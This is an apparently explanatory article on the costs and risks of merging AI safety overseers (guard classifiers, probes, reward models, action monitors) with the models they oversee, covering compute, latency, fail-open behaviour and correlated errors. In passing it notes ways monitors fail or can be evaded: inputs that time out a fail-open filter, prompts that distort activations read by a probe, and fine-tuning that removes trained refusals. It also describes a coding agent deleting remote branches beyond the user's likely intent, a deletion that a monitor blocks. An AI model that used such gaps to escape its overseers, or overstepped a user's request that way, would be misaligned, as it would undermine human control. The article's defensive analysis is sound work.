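# Engineering pressure to merge AI overseers with the models they oversee

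## Overseers, the models they oversee, and what merging means

An AI overseer is a model, or part of one, that scores, checks, reports on or blocks what another AI model does. Companies that build chatbots and software agents use several overseers alongside their main model. Some score the main model's answers during training, and others screen users' requests and the model's answers or review the commands an agent is about to run. Every overseer uses computing power, adds delay and can fail, so engineers always have a reason to build the checking into the main model itself. Doing so conflicts with the separation of duties, an old rule from accounting and computer security that whoever carries out an action should not also approve it.

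The policy is the model that does the work. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. For a chatbot, each action is the next piece of text. Merging means making the overseer and the policy share weights, computation or context, up to the point where no separate overseer remains. Terminology varies in the literature. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "oversight" for governance and review after the fact, and use "control" for whatever constrains a system beforehand or while it runs. By their definitions, a filter that blocks a dangerous answer is a control. The term "overseer" covers both oversight and control.

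### How a language model runs and learns

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the network processes the tokens through its layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate values the layers compute are called activations. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

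Each pass would mostly repeat the work of the one before, so the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, known as keys and values, in a KV cache. This lets the model continue a text without reprocessing those tokens. A second model cannot ordinarily use that cache. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds even for a checker made by retraining a copy of the policy, because retraining changes the intermediate activations. The whole checker therefore has to run to judge an answer that the policy has already processed.

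Weights change only during training. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task, such as following instructions or labelling text as unsafe. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model whose weights stay fixed while something else learns is called "frozen".

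### Overseers during training

The best-known use of an overseer in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict them. In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to raise the scores. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal of this kind of training as

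J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where θ stands for the policy's weights, τ for an answer that the policy produces, R(τ) for the reward that the answer earns, and E for the average over the answers that the policy tends to give. The optimiser can change only θ. What the developers want from the policy reaches it through R, and so do any mistakes in the scoring.

When an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming, a verifier can supply R instead. The verifier may be a short program that runs tests on the policy's code, or another language model that compares an answer with stated requirements.

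A single score for a long answer does not show which part earned it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which set the standard template for training on human feedback, therefore adds a critic, a network that predicts the reward a partial answer will earn but does not set the standard for that reward. Shen and colleagues define the advantage of a step as A = Q − V, where V is the expected reward given the text so far and Q is the expected reward once the policy has taken that step. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 for a half-written answer and the next step raises the expected reward to 0.8, the advantage is 0.2, and training makes the policy more likely to take that step again.

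*HetRL* (2025) lists four models in a full PPO run. They are the policy, a frozen copy of the original policy that keeps the new one from drifting too far, the reward model, which is also frozen, and the critic, which learns alongside the policy. The reward model and the critic can differ from the policy in design, but developers often save resources by making the critic a "value head", an extra output attached to the policy's own network, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Shen and colleagues explain that group relative policy optimisation, a later method, saves memory by dropping the critic and instead comparing each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers in the same group.

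### One request through a serving pipeline

After training, the policy is deployed and a different set of overseers takes over. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example involving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which is a model that works on a programmer's files and runs commands. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project).

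In a typical pipeline, a guard classifier checks a request to tidy up branches before the policy receives it. A guard classifier is an overseer that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) presents a compact model for this stage that handles both moderation and personal data detection in one forward pass. The request to tidy up branches would not trigger either check.

The next step is generation, in which the policy processes the request, fills its KV cache and writes its reply token by token. An agent's reply contains both prose and tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software will carry out.

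The model's prose passes through an output check, often another guard classifier. Operators must decide which categories of risk to screen for, how high a score must be to block an answer, and what the user gets instead (*Data Security in Large Language Models*, 2025). If the user watches the answer appear word by word, a check on the finished text comes too late. Streaming checkers score the text token by token and can cut an unsafe answer short. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) studies them on models that run on a user's own machine.

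A harmless-looking reply can still carry a harmful command, so an agent needs a monitor, an overseer that reviews its actions or reasoning. In Anthropic's case, the agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, selected some by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Claude Code's auto mode allows low-risk operations such as reading files without review, but it sends a deletion like this to a monitor that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible, and return the reason to the agent. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that auto mode had become the default setting in Claude Code by August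 2026.

Few of these checks are used in every system. A chatbot that takes no actions needs no action monitor, and some operators add checks elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists checks on the hardware, the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. The report calls stacking such safeguards defence-in-depth and defines it as using independent layers, so that one still holds when another fails. Merging an overseer with the model it oversees can directly affect this independence.

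### Degrees of merging

How close an overseer is to the policy depends on whether the two share weights, went through the same training, or work from the same context (the text a model is given), and on whether one reuses the other's computation.

The overseer in *GLiGuard* (2026) is far removed from the models it oversees. It is a small classifier built on a text encoder, a network that reads and labels text but does not write it, and it isn't derived from any particular chat model. Operators can attach this kind of guard to many different applications. Llama Guard 3 is closer to the models it screens. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, so it starts from the same pre-training as Meta's chat model of that size.

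Krishna and colleagues tested a much closer arrangement as one of their baselines. After the policy finished its answer, they added a turn to the same conversation asking the same model whether the text was harmful. The KV cache was already in memory, so only the question and the verdict needed new computation. Two other designs work from the policy's internals. An adapter is a small set of added weights that lets a frozen model do a second task. Zibakhsh and colleagues built one, ToRA, that turns a text generator into its own streaming checker. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, like the one on Claude in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

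| Arrangement | Example | Weights | Training | Context | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, another developer | GLiGuard screening a Llama chat model | Separate | Separate | A copy of the prompt or answer | Separate |
| Separate model, same family | Llama Guard 3 screening Llama 3.1 8B | Same starting point, then different | Pre-training in common, fine-tuning separate | A copy of the prompt or answer | Separate |
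| Same weights, fresh context | Auto mode's monitor, if the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6 | Identical | Identical | User messages and commands only | Separate |
| Same weights, same conversation | The added question tested by Krishna and colleagues | Identical | Identical | The whole conversation | KV cache in common, new passes for the verdict |
| Shared network with an adapter | ToRA on the model Qwen3-0.6B | The policy's, plus a small added set | Separate: the policy stays frozen | The whole conversation, through the policy's cache | Lower layers and KV cache in common |
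| Probe on activations | Anthropic's probe on Claude | Own weights only in a small classifier | Normally separate, on a finished policy | Whatever the policy has processed | Nearly all in common |
| No run-time overseer | A downloaded model running without filters | Only the policy's | Past overseers shaped the policy | No second reader | No second computation |

The table doesn't mark a point at which overseer and policy become one, and an overseer's position in it can change easily. In auto mode, when the agent runs on one of Anthropic's Opus models, the monitor is a separate model of the same family. If the user switches the agent to Sonnet 4.6, policy and monitor have identical weights, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Manheim and Homewood find the same ambiguity outside AI. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine plus an overseer, or as one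 system that includes a person. They treat the choice as a management decision that affects how people then run the system.

The arrangements also can't be ranked on a single scale of how merged they are. An adapter reuses more of the policy's computation than a copy of the policy running in a fresh context does. Yet developers can retrain the adapter without changing the policy, whereas any change to the policy's weights also changes a judge that shares them. Krishna and colleagues base their case for adapters on this difference. A separate guard is expensive to run but easy to update. Training the policy itself for safety adds no running cost, but it ties safety to the model's general abilities, so developers have to retrain and redeploy the whole model to fix a newly discovered threat. They argue that an adapter has a low running cost and can be updated independently.

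The last arrangement relies on safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe as "baked into the model parameters". *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that these are weak on their own because whoever controls the weights can fine-tune the good behaviour away, while checks in the serving software can survive such tampering unless the same person also controls that software. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine falls under that exception and can delete a separate guard at least as easily as retrain the policy.

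Sharing computation also differs from being trained together. ToRA shares much of its computation with its policy, but Zibakhsh and colleagues froze the policy and trained only the adapter and its classification layer, so the policy had no chance to adjust to its overseer. The policy never receives the checker's results. The researchers confirmed that the policy's output was the same with the checker on or off, apart from rounding differences caused by code compilation.

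Conversely, a critic can learn in the same run as the policy without sharing any weights with it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two as "trained simultaneously". When the critic is a value head on the policy, they share both computation and training.

Training can also tie an overseer to a policy in a way that a diagram of how the components connect will not show. During reinforcement learning, a reward model stays frozen, but the policy changes in response to its scores and learns whatever earns a high one. The same can happen with an overseer that developers built for deployment. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which monitoring became unreliable once developers optimised a system on a monitor's scores. The chain of thought, for instance, became a poorer guide to what the model was doing. A probe or guard classifier that starts out independent can therefore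 become much less useful, even if its own weights never change, when developers use its verdicts to train the model it checks.

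## What a separate overseer costs in compute, delay and reliability

A separate overseer has to process the policy's text a second time. The extra computation depends mainly on the overseer's size and how many tokens it processes. Delay depends more on when the check runs, and reliability on how many parts must work at once.

### Compute

For each token it processes, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight. That factor is the same for overseer and policy, so it cancels out in a comparison, and the extra computation is roughly

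extra cost ≈ (n ÷ N) × (t ÷ T)

where n and N are the numbers of weights in the overseer and the policy, and t and T are the numbers of tokens each of them processes. Suppose a policy with 70 billion weights receives a prompt of 1,500 tokens and writes an answer of 500. A guard classifier with 8 billion weights reads both, plus 500 tokens of its own instructions. The size ratio is 8/70, or about 0.114, and the token ratio is 2,500/2,000, or 1.25, so the guard adds about 14%. If the operator checks the prompt first and then the whole exchange, the guard reads 4,500 tokens in all and adds about 26%.

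Using Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They add that prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens processed, so most of the possible savings are in processing prompts rather than generating responses. Checking every interaction with a model comparable to the one being overseen can add up to the full cost of the original service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They give this as their reason for developing probes, which Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini, its main language model.

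The formula is easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 has roughly 700 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. An 8-billion-weight guard would need about 1% as much memory as DeepSeek V3 but would add more than 20% to the computation per token.

Agents can raise t quickly. Consider an agent that takes 50 actions, each adding 1,000 tokens to its transcript. The policy keeps a KV cache, so it processes only 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript before every action processes 1,275,000. Even at 8/70 of the policy's size, this monitor does almost three times as much computation as the policy. Keeping its own KV cache would cut the monitor's computation to about 11% of the policy's, but the operator must then hold a second cache in memory for the whole session.

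### Memory and speed

Counting operations is a poor guide to speed when a model writes for one person. A model can read many tokens of a prompt at once, but for every token it writes, the hardware has to load the weights from memory again. The time per token is at least

(W + B × K) ÷ M

where W is the size of the weights, B the number of conversations running together, K the size of one conversation's KV cache, and M the memory bandwidth, meaning how much data the memory can deliver per second.

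*Inference Arithmetic*, an online guide, gives the example of a 69-billion-weight model running with a bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds. Writing one token takes 12.75 milliseconds, with about 10.3 spent loading weights and the rest loading caches. The hardware would need to process about 295 tokens at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

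A user waits as long for the model to write one token as for it to read about 350. An overseer's delay therefore depends heavily on how much it writes. On the same hardware, an overseer of that size could read 1,024 tokens and reply with a single token in about 50 milliseconds. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning first, it would need about 2.6 seconds.

A streaming guard on a personal device slows the policy because it runs once for every token the policy writes, even though it writes no text itself. Each run loads a second set of weights and a second cache from the same memory the policy uses. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the effect on one graphics processor, using a policy and a guard with 0.6 billion weights each. The guard cut the policy's speed from 336 tokens per second to 181 and took up about 2 gibibytes of memory, a little over half for weights and the rest for its cache.

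Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity went unused during that test, because the chip performed only about one operation for each byte it loaded. The researchers' adapter, ToRA, uses this spare capacity. They calculate that it adds 41% to the arithmetic for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, yet it slows the policy by less than 4%, because most of the extra arithmetic uses weights that the chip has already loaded for the policy.

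The advantage is smaller in a data centre. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that a server can load weights once for all the conversations it runs together, but must load each conversation's cache separately. A shared guard's weights therefore add little overhead per user when traffic is heavy. ToRA's extra arithmetic would slow a processor with no idle capacity, and Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that ToRA's advantage may shrink when many conversations run together.

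Memory capacity still matters on a busy server. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate bottleneck, alongside bandwidth and the time chips spend synchronising. The memory a guard uses can't hold users' caches, so the server can handle fewer conversations at a time. Moving the guard to another machine frees that memory, but it requires more hardware and sends every check over the network.

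### When the check runs

Overseers that use the same amount of compute can cause very different delays. A small classifier that checks prompts can run while the policy is still processing them, so Cunningham and colleagues expect it not to delay the first word of the answer. A separate classifier that checks answers always lags behind the policy by at least one forward pass, because it can't start on a token until the policy has produced it.

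The table below is based on a 500-token answer generated at the earlier example's rate of 12.75 milliseconds per token. The waits don't include the guard's own running time.

| When the check runs | Extra wait for the first words | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| On each token, before the user sees it | Almost none, but every token waits for the guard | Everything from the first flagged token on |
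| On chunks of 50 tokens, before the user sees them | About 0.6 seconds | The flagged chunk and everything after it |
| On the whole answer, before the user sees it | About 6.4 seconds | The whole answer |
| On the whole answer, after the user has seen it | None | Later answers only |
| After the session | None | Later sessions only |

Commercial services commonly check answers in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide to Amazon's hosted models, describes a default mode that holds back each part of an answer until the guard has scanned it. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers gateway software that passes traffic between applications and models, explains that smaller chunks let the guard reject an answer sooner but require more calls to it. With 50-token chunks, a 500-token answer takes ten calls. If the guard rereads the whole answer so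 far on each call, it processes 2,750 tokens instead of 500. Reading each chunk alone avoids that extra processing but may miss harm that only becomes clear across several chunks.

Amazon and Microsoft also let customers remove the wait by using an asynchronous mode, which shows the user text at once while the guard checks it in the background. The guard can stop an answer partway but can't take back what the user has already read or copied. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* guaranteed a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text, which is enough for a password or a short set of instructions. Amazon's guard also can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

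Microsoft announced asynchronous filtering as a way to reduce delay, but acknowledged that it could make the service less safe and offered it only to approved customers. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a developer toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and in large blocks. It lists several fixes suggested by users, including switching the safety filter to asynchronous mode.

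A check after the session adds no delay and can find patterns that no single answer shows, such as a harmful project spread over many harmless-looking questions. The operator can then close the account or improve the other safeguards. For an agent, a check after the session is often too late. For example, a review that evening would not have stopped Claude Code from deleting the remote branches.

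### Availability and what happens when a guard fails

Every separate part of a pipeline can also stop working. Take a prompt guard, a policy, an output guard and an action monitor, each of which works 99.9% of the time. If every request needs all four and they fail independently, the system works for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

or 99.6% of the time. The policy alone would be down for about 9 hours a year, and the full chain for about 35. In practice the parts often depend on the same data centre or network, so some of their failures coincide and the total is somewhat lower.

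This calculation assumes that the system fails closed, refusing or delaying requests when an overseer isn't working. A system that fails open lets those requests through unchecked. If such a system handles ten million requests a day and its guard works 99.9% of the time, guard outages don't interrupt service, but an average of 10,000 requests a day go unchecked.

Microsoft designed the content filter on the OpenAI models it hosts to fail open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The application receives a success status code, and the answer ends with the normal marker. Only an error message in the filter's part of the response shows that no check took place, so Microsoft advises developers to look for it.

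Because of the time limit, the most requests could go unchecked at the busiest times, when heavy load is likely to slow the filter. In principle, someone could also get around the filter by sending inputs that take it unusually long to process.

Other companies leave the choice to the operator. API7, another maker of gateway software, provides a "fail_open" setting for its guards and sets it to false in its example. Failing open is reasonable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but an agent with permission to delete files should wait for the guard to recover.

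Merging removes most of this problem. A probe runs during the policy's forward pass, so it is rarely down while the policy is up. If the policy crashes, there is no answer to check. The surrounding software still has to act on the probe's score, and a bug in that software can disable the safeguard without a visible outage.

### Routes without a safeguard

A working guard can also miss traffic on a route that nobody has connected it to. Microsoft's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Its check for malicious instructions hidden in documents works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. Kong's software checks only users' input by default, so an operator who also wants to check the model's answers has to change a setting.

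A separate guard and the gateway that calls it can also get out of sync. In API7's example, the operator has to specify the guard's name, version, region and access credentials. A gateway set to an old version would keep applying old rules after the safety team had written new ones, and expired credentials would cut it off from the guard. Merged designs have a similar problem. A probe reads the activations of one particular set of weights, so the operator has to test it again, and often retrain it, whenever those weights change. A guard that reads only text can usually stay in place when the operator replaces the model it oversees.

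Election safeguards provided a public example in 2024. Anthropic had promised to direct people who asked Claude about voting to a reliable source of information. It planned to add this to its chatbot first and hoped to improve controls later in its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Claude never recommended the promised site when journalists asked it six questions. A spokesperson said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the feature. ChatGPT, asked the same questions, didn't direct users to its own promised site either.

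The results for Meta and Google show the difference between routes more clearly. Their chatbots consistently gave cautious stock answers, sending people to an official website or suggesting a web search. In an earlier test through the developer interfaces, their models had given inaccurate information. Some of the difference may have arisen because the chatbots were tested weeks later, after the companies had seen the questions, and six questions are a small sample. Still, the companies had told Proof News to expect more careful answers from the chatbots. PBS reported that a Meta spokesman called the earlier results "meaningless" because they didn't match what people see in a chatbot, and said that developers who use the API should read a guide to responsible use. People who used other companies' products built on Meta's models therefore relied on each developer to supply a safeguard that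 Meta's own chatbot already had.

### The case for building the check in

Apart from cost, these gaps are the best reason for merging. When developers train a model to refuse certain requests, the refusal is part of the weights, so it is present wherever the model runs, including the company's chatbot, its API and a copy on someone's laptop. Nobody has to connect it to each new product or decide what should happen when it times out. On a downloaded model it may be the only safeguard, because the user's requests never reach a server where the developer could run a guard.

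*Beyond Training* explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusal away. A check built into a downloaded model therefore doesn't protect against a determined person with some technical skill. It still protects ordinary users, and is worth having because most people who install a model have no wish to retrain it.

People who use a hosted model through an API never receive the weights, so the reply doesn't apply to them unless the company also sells fine-tuning. They can still try to get past a trained refusal with carefully written prompts, and Kramár and colleagues judge current training too weak to withstand such attacks. A company that hosts its own model can also route traffic from every interface through a separate guard on its servers, without merging the guard into the model.

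The argument from portability also supports only one kind of merging, in which developers train the check into the policy itself so that it reliably stays with the model. Probes and adapters are separate add-ons, only 9.3 mebibytes in ToRA's case, and anyone who installs the model can leave them out.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe training the main model to classify harmful requests as the most direct approach, but they warn that it could harm the model's other abilities, make later fixes harder and further complicate an already complex training process. They chose designs that reuse the main model's computation and leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's trust and safety lead told PBS that the company added its election safeguard outside the model because "our model is not trained frequently enough to provide real-time information" about particular elections.

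## The case for keeping the overseer separate

Companies hire a second person to approve payments, even though this adds a salary and slows every payment. Banks, nuclear regulators and designers of secure computers accept similar expense and delay. Their reasons for separating duties predate modern AI and help show what a developer loses by merging an overseer with its policy.

### Where the rule comes from

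Accountants divide the work of making a payment among several people: one authorises it, another records it, a third handles the money, and a fourth compares the company's books with the bank's statement. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, the US Government Accountability Office asks federal agencies to divide duties like this so that nobody controls every key part of a transaction. A clerk who both approves and pays invoices can invent a supplier and pay it, but needs an accomplice once those jobs are divided. The division also catches honest mistakes, because the person checking the books works from the bank's statement, which the clerk didn't write.

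Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), list "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the command.

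Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "least common mechanism", is to minimize the machinery that several users share and depend on, since anything they share can accidentally carry information between them. A third, "economy of mechanism", is to keep protective machinery small and simple enough for people to inspect. This principle can support either side of the argument about merging, because a merged system has fewer parts, but a small separate guard is easier to examine than a large policy with the guard's job mixed into it. Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs careful review.

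Separation of duties later became control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards institute. The control's text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, requires organisations to list the duties to separate and set people's access rights to match. For example, staff who control access to a system should not also audit its use. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". Like the accounting rule, the control makes wrongdoing harder for one person but isn't presented as a way to stop two people who work together.

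Nuclear regulators apply the same idea to machines. A reactor's control system keeps it at the desired power, and its protection system shuts it down in an emergency. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criterion 24, the two may share parts only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after a shared part failed. IEC 61511, an international safety standard for plants such as refineries, likewise calls for the emergency shutdown system to be independent of the ordinary control system, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

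A useful test for merged AI overseers is whether a single failure could defeat the policy and all of its safeguards, because this test still lets an overseer share parts of the policy model. A probe that reads the policy's activations would fail the test if it were the only safeguard, since a prompt that distorts those activations could defeat the policy and the probe together. The same probe could pass if a separate guard classifier were also in place.

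Banks apply the rule to statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely borrowers are to default. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current guidance for large US banks, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. It also warns that several models can fail at once if they share data, assumptions or methods.

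The new guidance is a weak precedent in some respects. It sets no enforceable standards, and it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank arranges its departments. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that deploys a language model therefore has to decide for itself how independent the model's overseers should be.

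### Four questions to ask of an AI overseer

These precedents suggest four questions:

1. Does the overseer err on different cases from the policy?
2. Can the policy's training change the overseer?
3. Does the overseer have its own view of the evidence?
4. Can the overseer stop the action?

It matters that an overseer and the model it oversees make different errors, because two copies of the same model can make the same mistake with no contact between them. These correlated errors can do the same kind of damage as collusion in an accounts department, but they don't require a willing accomplice, as a dishonest clerk does.

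Letting a policy's training change its overseer is risky for the same reason as letting a user's program edit its own permissions. In the computers that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, users' programs can't reach the table that limits their access to memory. But when a critic is built as a value head on the policy, the updates that change the policy also change the critic, and a judge that shares the policy's weights can shift in the same way. Freezing the overseer prevents this, although a policy that trains on its scores can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

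Auditors compare a company's books with the bank's statement because the statement is independent evidence. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this pattern. It never receives the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken one can't influence its verdict. However, it may also lack an explanation that would have justified a harmless command.

The power to stop an action depends mostly on the software around the overseer. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Microsoft's asynchronous content filter is also separate, but it can act too late. Manheim and Homewood draw on management research that defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By that definition, an overseer that can only write to a log has no control.

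Separate weights do not guarantee a good answer to any of the four questions. Even when auto mode's monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it has its own view of the evidence and can block a command. A separately built guard does worse on both points if it reads only the agent's summary of its work and reports at the end of the day.

### How much a second check adds

The value of different errors can be calculated. Suppose two overseers check the same harmful cases, and a case gets through only if both miss it. If their false-negative rates are m1 and m2, the share of harmful cases that both miss is

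m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the two fail independently, and it can reach 1 only if they miss exactly the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence. The second is the covariance of the misses, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability m is √(m(1−m)).

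If two overseers each miss 10% of harmful cases and fail independently, both miss 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate rises by 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) to 5.5%. The second overseer then catches only 45% of the cases the first one misses, instead of 90%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
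|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when overseers are accurate. A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the joint miss rate for two overseers that each miss 10%, but raises it elevenfold for two that each miss 1%. When both overseers have the same miss rate m, the correlated part of the joint miss rate exceeds the independent part once the correlation ρ is above about m.

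A weak but independent overseer can therefore be as useful as a strong correlated one. If two overseers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same case 5.5% of the time. Pairing the first with an independent overseer that misses 55% of cases gives the same joint rate. However, if either overseer can block a request, their false alarms add up, and correlation helps by making them overlap. Two overseers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests together block about 2% of them if independent, and about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.5.

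The formula also assumes that the harmful cases in a test resemble those that occur in deployment. Attackers look for prompts that get past every check, so the joint miss rate under attack may be much higher than the rate measured on ordinary traffic.

### Programs written separately that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. Software engineers hoped that versions written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

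Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence problem, in which the software reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

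The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults always involved programs from both universities.

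The programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when writing a check for whether three points lay on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so it couldn't catch any of the second's failures from this fault, yet the correlation between their failures was only about 0.4. Two overseers with very different miss rates can likewise have only moderately correlated failures even when one misses everything the other misses.

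Independence was a bad assumption, but the extra programs were still valuable. By Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed about 700 tests in a million, and the average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as independence predicts, but only about a fiftieth as many failures as a single program had. For two programs with the average failure rate, this implies a correlation between their failures of less than 0.02.

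The programs in the experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters disputed the findings, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

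### Correlated errors between language models

Language models from different companies may have even more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models choose the same wrong answer. It used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

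On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face's questions, most of which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

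Shared mistakes matter when an overseer judges answers by comparing them with its own. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their mistakes as correct wherever the judging model had made the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judging model.

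Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges assessed written answers. Nine models marked the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured each pair's similarity separately, as agreement beyond the level that the two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

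Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, against 67% for the more capable Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. Their evidence is correlational, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

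#### How many independent judges a panel contains

Developers often try to reduce the errors of a single judge by asking several and taking the majority verdict. The standard estimate of how much independent information n judges provide is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, adding judges without limit could never take the total above 2.6.

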